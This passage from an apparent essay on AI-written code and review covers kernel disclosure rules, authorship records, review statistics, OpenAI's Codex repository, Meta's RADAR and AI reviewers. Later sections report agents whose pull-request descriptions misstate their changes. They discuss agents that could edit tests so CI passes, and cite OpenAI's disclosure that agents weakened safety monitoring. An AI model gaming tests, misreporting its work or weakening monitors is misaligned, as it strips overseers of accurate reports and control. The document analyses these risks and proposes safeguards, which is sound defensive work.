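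The project had no way to make them do so. Someone in the July discussion pointed out that contributors can deny using AI, and that nobody can prove otherwise. Corbet thought that many people didn't know the rule. At least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting patches.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits to Linux 7.3 by mid-October carried the label, although developers believe AI use is much more common. If half of all the commits involved AI, then so did about 44% of the unlabelled ones (40 of every 90). A reviewer who read unlabelled commits less carefully, assuming no AI was involved, would be wrong about that 44%.

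On 8 October the maintainers agreed to remove the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now supported the change. By early November the published rules no longer had a section on attribution. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) slightly overstates the change. Pinchart (2026) had noted in July that a separate kernel document also asks contributors to disclose generated code, and the October proposal left that document alone. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to be told how a patch was made, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers can read the cover letter, but it doesn't become part of the code's permanent history.

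The kernel's current rules require more evidence about the code itself. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to reproduce it, then write, build and test a fix. It must also state what it couldn't build, test or reproduce, which is information a reviewer can act on whether a person or an AI wrote the patch.

### A ban at QEMU and no required label at Python

In June 2025, QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, banned contributions believed to contain AI output. Its contributors sign the same certificate as the kernel's, and its maintainers decided that nobody could confidently certify the licensing of AI output. A ban spares reviewers from reading openly AI-written changes, but it has the same enforcement problem as a label and gives contributors an even stronger reason to hide their use of AI.

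Python's core developers welcome disclosure of AI use but don't require it. Their guide tells contributors to be ready to explain how they used an AI tool and what it changed. This places no burden on honest contributors, and reviewers can still ask questions. But reviewers can't filter submissions by whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Undisclosed AI use can also damage trust between colleagues. The Tom's Hardware article *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code, says yes to Copilot* describes how contributors to the game engine GZDoom broke away after a dispute over AI-written code that the project's leader hadn't disclosed.

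### Lines and sessions

A label in the commit message covers the whole commit, even if a person wrote half of it. Agent Trace, a format that the coding-tool company Cursor published in January 2026, can record authorship line by line. A simplified record for `lateFee` might be:

```json
{
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "9c41e7a" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/late-fee.ts",
    "conversations": [{
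      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-5.5" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 1, "end_line": 7 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

A review tool could shade those seven lines to show reviewers which parts of a mixed file came from an agent. If a person then repairs the sixth line by changing `days` to `Math.min(days, 20)`, Git attributes the whole line to that person, although the agent wrote most of it. Agent Trace has a "mixed" category for this, but a tool has to detect the edit and apply the label. Reformatting causes the same problem across many lines. If a developer combines several commits into one before merging, Git gives the combined commit a new identifier. Unless a tool updates the record, it then refers to a commit that is no longer in the project's history.

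A session record keeps the work that led to the code. Entire, a company founded by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, released a tool for this in February 2026. It saves what it calls checkpoints, which contain the prompts, the agent's replies and the commands it ran. The tool stores them on a separate branch of the project and adds a line with the checkpoint's identifier to the commit message. In simplified form, part of the log for `lateFee` could read:

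```
step 1   task   "1% per full day overdue, up to a maximum of 20%"
step 2   read   src/invoice.ts
step 9   edit   src/late-fee.ts
step 11  run    npm test    1 passed
```

The first line contains the 20% maximum, which appears nowhere in the code or its tests. A reviewer who compared the request with the function would have a good chance of catching the mistake. Full logs are too long to read during review, so most of the benefit probably comes from showing the reviewer the original request.

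| Record | Typical size | Privacy risk | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the commit message | Under 100 bytes | Low | People leave it off |
| Line-by-line attribution | A few hundred bytes per passage | Shows how much each developer relies on AI | Later edits, reformatting, combined commits |
| Session record | Often megabytes | Passwords, customer data, abandoned attempts | Too long to read; misses work done in other tools |

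At a company with 800 developers who each open 44 pull requests a month, roughly like the one that doubled its output, session logs would grow by about 35 GB a month, or 420 GB a year. This assumes one session per pull request and 1 MB per session. Storing that is cheap, but Git normally downloads every branch when someone copies a project, so large projects would need to keep the logs elsewhere.

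Privacy is a harder problem. Developers paste error messages containing customer details into prompts, and agents read configuration files that contain passwords. Entire's tool tries to remove secrets before saving a session, but no filter will catch all of them, and in a public project anyone could read what it missed. Managers could also use the logs to judge employees, who might then ask their awkward questions in a tool that keeps no record.

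### Review rates in 2,135 repositories

Even incomplete traces let researchers measure how people review AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 public repositories from AI developers and larger organisations with notable AI projects. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had traceable AI use. Its detection methods matched nothing from early 2024, before agents were common, so false alarms are probably rare. But the 17% is a minimum, since many people leave no trace of their AI use.

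About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI had a formal review by another person. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | AI-assisted changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 opened, 70% reviewed | 10 opened, 70% reviewed |
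| Ben | 10 opened, 90% reviewed | 90 opened, 90% reviewed |
| All changes counted equally | 72% reviewed | 88% reviewed |
| Each person counted equally | 80% reviewed | 80% reviewed |

Ana's colleagues review 70% of her changes and Ben's review 90% of his, whether or not AI helped write them. AI-assisted changes get reviewed less often overall only because Ana opens most of them. The gap in the real data may likewise exist because the people who use AI most work in teams that review less, so it is poor evidence that reviewers neglect changes because an AI wrote them.

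The volume of changes seems to matter more. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, presumably with automation. The share of these accounts' changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to a low of under 30%. Part of the fall comes from changes in which repositories were active, because the typical rate in a fixed set of repositories was 40%.

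Comments per line of code also fell, to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention, which is plausible. But regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%. If a reviewer leaves two comments on a change whether it has 50 lines or 150, the rate per line drops by two thirds with no loss of effort. The similar fall in both groups is also hard to interpret because the second group includes an unknown amount of AI-written code.

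### Descriptions that don't match the code

A pull request's description is also a record of what the agent did, and the agent usually writes it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, a January 2026 study of 23,247 pull requests from five agents, found serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7% of them. The researchers scored each description automatically, for example by checking whether a pull request that claims to include tests changes any test files. When they checked 600 cases by hand, they found that the score had caught only 55% of the clear mismatches and that 26% of its warnings were wrong, so the true rate is probably somewhat above 1.7%.

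Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the 406 mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. The mismatched ones they merged took 56 hours on average, compared with 16 for the others. Much of the gap in acceptance comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the mismatches, of which maintainers accepted only eight. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. The researchers advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of the mismatched pull requests were unfinished work that nobody would have merged anyway.

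The 62% is more worrying for oversight because it means that, outside Copilot, maintainers merged 107 of 172 changes whose descriptions the method had flagged as badly wrong. Some of those flags were false alarms, and some maintainers may have read the code and found it fine. But a reviewer who uses the description to decide where to look can miss whatever it leaves out, and descriptions that understated the change were the second most common kind of mismatch. Software could compare the description with the code before a person reviews the pull request, and an agent's summary of its own session needs the same kind of check.

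### Whether authorship matters if the code is good

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks it matters whether developers understand what they submit, not which tools they use. In October he compared restricting AI to forbidding compilers so that programmers could prove themselves in assembly code, the human-readable form of machine instructions. He hasn't always opposed disclosure; in a 2025 message, he wanted contributors to label any tool-assisted patch and explain how they had used the tool, with no special treatment for AI. His October message answered Laurent Pinchart, who, according to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), had argued that a project should state what it expects even if some people will cheat.

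Torvalds is wrong because reviewers can't easily tell whether code is good. They use what they know about the author to decide how closely to read, which is why Kroah-Hartman wanted the label. But there is little evidence that labels change what reviewers do. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, many practitioners said they would be stricter with AI-written changes, but in the experiment by Singh and colleagues the label had no statistically supported effect. At the company that doubled its output, labelled changes took about 20% longer to review, though those changes may have been harder to review.

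A label also becomes less useful to reviewers as AI use spreads. If 90% of changes carry it, as at that company, it hardly helps reviewers choose which ones to read. It may even penalise honest contributors, because anyone who expects labelled code to be treated more strictly has a good reason to leave the label off.

Records of authorship may be more useful after the merge. Suppose a team discovers that one model version often forgets maximums like the one in `lateFee`. If every commit names the model, the team can list all the functions that version wrote and check them in an afternoon. The plain `LLM` label would have made this impossible, and moving disclosure to the cover letter makes it much harder. LPAR similarly complains that nobody will be able to tell whether AI-written code caused a future defect. The blog also argues that unmarked AI code could make the kernel's licence unenforceable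 in the United States, where purely AI-generated material gets no copyright. That seems exaggerated, because people wrote most of the kernel long before these tools existed.

A company can get these benefits more easily than a public project because it chooses its developers' tools. It can set up those tools to record the model version and a link to the original task in every commit, without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. A public project such as the Linux kernel accepts patches from strangers, who use whatever tools they like.

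Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly for the understanding that Torvalds expects. In their "comprehension audits", meant mainly for leading AI companies, independent auditors pick a piece of work at short notice and question the people responsible, who have to answer without AI help. If nobody can explain an important part, any release that depends on it stops until somebody can. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would find at least one failure with a probability of

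1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99%.

At a failure rate of 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same assurance. Nobody has tried such an audit yet, and each would take experts hours. But the method has an advantage over a label, because leaving something out of the record doesn't help anyone pass.

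## Rebuilding test pipelines and review tools around AI authors

Authorship records help a team trace faults after a merge, but somebody still has to decide whether to merge each change. Most companies make that decision with tools designed for human authors, such as a diff that lists the changed files one after another. To adapt review to AI authors, a team at OpenAI handed almost all of it to agents, while Salesforce reorganised large changes so that people could keep reviewing them.

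### OpenAI's repository with no hand-written code

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started a product in an empty repository and ruled out writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests, CI configuration and documentation. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the repository had about a million lines after five months. Three engineers, later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

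The engineers couldn't have read all the code. Their figures imply about 430 working days in total (1,500 ÷ 3.5), or some 3,400 hours. Reading a million lines once, at 300 lines an hour, would take 3,300 hours, which is nearly all of that time.

One team using Codex worked on the repository and the pipeline. When Codex failed at something, they asked what tool, rule or document it lacked, and had Codex add it. They first put all their guidance in one long instruction file, but it took up context that Codex needed for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and quality grades. CI checks that these documents are current and correctly linked.

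Custom lint rules (automatic checks on style and structure) enforce the architecture. Each business area has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. For example, a late-fee calculation and the page that displays it couldn't each depend on the other. Business areas access shared services, such as login, through a single interface. When Codex breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for repairing the code.

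The team also rebuilt its testing setup for agents to use. Each working copy of the code can run its own instance of the product, with its own logs. Codex can reproduce a bug in a browser, record a video of it, fix it, and record a second video of the result. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says the team kept changing build tools until a build took less than a minute.

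Few checks can block a merge. If a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change. This saves time but can hide real faults. If a fault makes a test fail on one run in five, and the team allows one rerun, the test will block the change only 4% of the time, when both runs fail.

Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews, and revises until those agents are satisfied. Human review of pull requests is optional, and by the time of the interview most of it happened after the merge. At first the authoring agents accepted every comment, and some changes were revised endlessly. The team then told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging, and let the authoring agents postpone or reject feedback. This is a sensible way to prevent endless revision, but it also makes the review a weaker check.

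Lopopolo writes that the repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility" and that its code needn't match human tastes. Even so, several of its features should help people too:

| Feature | Use to an agent | Use to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Short guide to the documentation | Finds what it needs without loading everything | A table of contents for newcomers |
| Plans and decision logs beside the code | Can resume earlier work | Show why the code is the way it is |
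| One-way layers | Limit where new code can go | Narrow down what a change can affect |
| Repair instructions in error messages | Fixes mistakes without asking | Fewer mistakes reach review |
| Videos of a bug and its fix | Confirm that the fix works | Show the result without reading code |

People can probably understand the repository's architecture, but it is unclear how well they can understand individual functions. Codex also wrote the documents that explain the code, so a person who relies on them has to trust that they are accurate. A video shows only the case that the agent recorded. OpenAI could measure how well its engineers understand the code with the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

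Lopopolo gives no figures for defects or reverts. The users were hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers, so mistakes had fairly minor consequences. OpenAI also sells Codex. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the method works elsewhere without similar investment, and says the team doesn't know how the architecture will hold up over years.

*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that such a setup should direct human input to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it.

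### Splitting and grouping large changes

In the survey that Murphy-Hill reported, 60% of developers said they came across oversized changes more often than before AI-assisted authoring, and 13% said less often. The simplest remedy is to have the agent submit a stack, a series of small pull requests that each build on the one before. Suppose the late-fee work has grown to 22 files. The agent could divide it into three parts:

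1. Rename the invoice field `amount` to `total` throughout the code (14 files).
2. Add `lateFee` and its tests (2 files).
3. Show the fee on invoices and in emails (6 files).

A reviewer can skim the renaming and concentrate on the calculation. If the reviewer wants a different field name, an agent can easily update the rest of the stack, which would be tedious for a person. Osmani also recommends small changes, and cites research on 33,707 agent pull requests, of which about 28% merged almost instantly. But a stack contains as many lines in total as a single large change, and each part can look fine while the whole lacks something, such as the 20% maximum.

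Salesforce's review system, Prizm, leaves the pull request whole and reorganises what the reviewer sees. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that AI tools had increased the company's code volume by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest pull requests had levelled off or fallen, which the company took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with them.

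Prizm first cuts the change into pieces without splitting any function. It sorts the pieces into broad groups by what the author seems to have intended, then merges groups that depend on each other, share files or serve a similar purpose. It also looks up the original task, earlier pull requests and past defects. The full analysis takes up to five minutes for a large change, so Prizm runs it in the background when the author opens the pull request. The reviewer sees the groups in the pull request description and specific warnings beside the code, each with its reasons.

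For the late-fee change, the groups might be "rename a field" (14 files), "calculate late fees" (2), "tell customers about fees" (5) and "let support staff cancel invoices" (1). A reviewer could easily overlook that last file in a list of 22, or in the third part of the stack. When the file has its own group, the reviewer will wonder why a late-fee change affects who can cancel invoices.

Appajodu and Boyapati's figures describe only the problem. They say early adoption showed the approach can scale, but they don't report whether reviewers became faster or caught more defects. A model could also put the cancellation file under "rename a field", where nobody would look closely. Ordinary software could prevent some of these mistakes by redoing the renaming itself and checking that the 14 files match the result. A reviewer could then skip those files.

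### What developers asked for

Developers who review agents' work have asked for something similar. In June 2026, Heander and colleagues published a participatory design study, in which the future users of a tool help design it. Seventeen practitioners described their difficulties with reviewing AI-written changes to several files, and the researchers turned these into a list of problems. Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch solutions using paper mock-ups and craft materials. A professional designer then built a prototype from the sketches.

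The participants wanted to review in three steps. They would start with an overview, such as a diagram of the affected parts or a guided tour of the agent's reasoning. Then they would review the files, with risk markings and an AI judge's verdicts shown as traffic lights. Finally, they would read the code in chunks, each the smallest set of edits that can be applied together without breaking the program or its tests. Each chunk would link to the part of the request that prompted it. They also wanted a "security cage" that limits what the agent can do on the reviewer's machine.

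JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) calls the underlying problem trust calibration, which means matching review effort to the risk of each part of a change.

The researchers evaluated the prototype by showing software professionals a video of it and asking for their opinions. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses as AI-generated, which left 43. On a five-point scale, the chunks scored highest at 3.91, followed by the file view at 3.69 and the overview at 3.50. About 63% expected to spend less effort on review than with their current tools. Respondents were most sceptical of the security cage, since several thought such limits belonged in the agent's settings. About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, and respondents didn't use the tool for the survey, so the results are better evidence of what developers want than of what works.

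The participants proposed marking a line as risky if people have rarely changed it. That would help with old, delicate code, but not with `lateFee`, which is new and has no history. A more elaborate score can use other information.

### Sending risky changes to people

Meta uses risk scores to decide which changes need a person at all. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR. A change written by one of Meta's agents goes through three stages:

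1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting law, and agent tasks without a good record. A task needs 60 days without a production incident, among other things.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Only the safest 20% of changes continue, or the safest 50% for tasks with a strong record.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

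If the change fails at any stage, a person reviews it. If it passes, it merges after a delay during which a person can still reject it. People's own changes go through a similar process, but by default only the safest 5% qualify.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close was over 330% lower than with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that it was several times shorter.

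The incident figure is less impressive than it sounds, because RADAR picks the safest changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Flagged changes then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate and unflagged changes at 0.44 times (0.4 ÷ 0.9), so the unflagged changes are nearly 14 times safer before anyone reviews them. Excluding sensitive code and using a stricter cut-off could explain much of the remaining gap.

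A small example shows how much depends on the score. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty, and people can carefully read only 100. The score picks the 100, and people catch 70% of the faults in what they read. If the score flags a share r of the faulty changes, and an automated check catches a share a of the faults in the other 900, the number of missed faults is

20 × [r × 0.3 + (1 − r) × (1 − a)]

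| Faulty changes the score flags | Missed with no check on the other 900 | Missed if an AI reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 15.8 | 8.8 |

If people instead skimmed all 1,000 changes and caught 40% of the faults, they would miss 12. With Meta's example rate of 60% and no other check, routing catches only slightly more faults than skimming, but it requires far less reading. A second check of the low-risk changes by an AI reviewer makes the result much less sensitive to the score's errors, assuming the reviewer catches the faults that the score missed as often as it catches others. If both rate code by how conventional it looks, they will tend to miss the same faults.

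The score also learns only from harm that somebody noticed, so it may never learn that short billing functions can be risky.

The 70% figure for human reviewers may not hold either. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written changes fell over the same period, so a general decline in standards doesn't explain this. Approval rose with the reviewer's experience and not simply with the date, which makes better agents a less likely explanation. Routing might help reviewers stay alert by showing them faulty changes more often. In the example, when the score flags 60% of faults, 12% of the flagged changes are faulty, compared with 2% of all changes.

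### How much AI reviewers catch

It is fair to assume that current AI reviewers catch half of faulty patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's models review 90 agent-written patches for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. Each model worked at three effort settings, which control how much it does before answering.

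| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

These were difficult cases because the usual tests had missed every fault. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the failed test checked. The reviewers also rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews. If 17% of patches that pass the tests are wrong, roughly the share for Django patches on this benchmark, then about 9% of the patches accepted by a reviewer with these error rates would be wrong.

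An Opus review cost about nine cents on average, compared with $25 for 15 minutes of a person's time at $100 an hour. At that price, a team should use AI review even though it misses so much, but it shouldn't let the AI's approval replace a person's on important changes. The researchers' conclusion that no setting is a strong gate is more credible because two of the three work for a company that makes an AI review gate.

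It is less clear that AI comments help people find faults. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs, with 48 problems planted across them. Some reviews started with only the code, some with a review by ChatGPT, and some with a review that was presented as automatic and correctly listed every planted problem.

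Developers given ChatGPT's review found more minor problems but did not find more serious ones. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly focused on the code it flagged, while developers working alone commented on a wider range of places. Neither kind of prepared review saved time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. The result for the perfect review matters more now because it suggests that even a much better AI reviewer may not save time if people still check its comments. The programs had at most 528 lines, though, and an AI reviewer might save more time on a change spread across 20 files.

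Developers like these tools. In Murphy-Hill's survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. In a field experiment described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred an AI that led the review to one that only answered questions, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Tufano and colleagues' experiment suggests these opinions could mislead, because someone who has worked through a list of AI comments may feel thorough without having looked elsewhere in the code.

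Who sees the AI's output also matters. Meta built a tool that suggests fixes in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which the suggestions made reviews take longer, because reviewers felt obliged to check them. In a second trial, Meta showed the fixes to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared. AI review comments could be handled similarly, with the authoring agent addressing them before it submits the change and the human reviewer reading the code before opening any that remain.

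### When the author and the reviewer are alike

The same AI product often writes a change and reviews it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review. The authoring product had reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product had reviewed 45,269 (some had both). The study doesn't show whether same-product reviews missed more defects. Even a different product's review can come from the same underlying model that wrote the change.

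Using a different model seems to help with some faults. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools mostly flagged different places, with 93.4% of the 617 flagged places caught by just one of the four. Running all four therefore raised many more concerns than running one would have, but the count doesn't show how many were real, or how many faults all four missed.

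Adding a different model as a reviewer doesn't help if none of the reviewers has the information needed to find the bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment with five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude, from the same family as the model that wrote the code, reliably caught textbook mistakes. But in all five runs it missed a bug that required specialist knowledge, an interest rate estimated by the wrong method. Each time, it raised a concern about sorting and declared the calculation correct. A panel of four models from three families had a similar range of detection rates, from 0% to 100%. Five functions are too few to give reliable rates, but missing information is a plausible explanation for the failures.

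Giving the reviewer the original request is therefore probably more useful than adding a second reviewer, and it takes almost no extra work. After that, a team could use a different company's model to review important changes, and send a change to a person when the two models disagree.

### Who may change the checks

All of these safeguards depend on checks that an agent may be able to edit. Suppose a test requires the late fee on a $100 invoice to be $20 after 150 days, but `lateFee` returns $150. The agent can fix the code by adding the missing cap on the fee, or change the test to expect $150, and CI will pass either way. Osmani therefore advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code.

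In OpenAI's repository, Codex writes the tests, lint rules and CI configuration, and often merges its own pull requests. By contrast, Meta's RADAR never automatically merges work from agent tasks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter the testing system without human oversight. Other safeguards are also at risk. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

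A team can protect its checks with tools it already has. On GitHub, a file called `CODEOWNERS` lists who must approve changes to each part of a project:

```
/tests/           @billing-leads
/lint-rules/      @platform-team
/risk-rules/      @platform-team
/.github/         @platform-team
```

The last line covers the CI configuration and, if the team keeps it in that folder, the `CODEOWNERS` file itself. The team also has to turn on the setting that makes these approvals compulsory. CI should run the approved version of the most important checks from the main branch. Otherwise an agent could switch off a check in the same pull request that fails it.

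A custom CI rule could let agents add tests freely but require a person's approval when an agent edits or deletes an existing one, or changes the setup that all the tests share. Requiring approval for every new test as well would create a large queue, because agents add tests constantly. Agents also need their own accounts, without permission to approve changes or alter the approval settings. If an agent can act through an engineer's login, it can approve its own edits to the tests.
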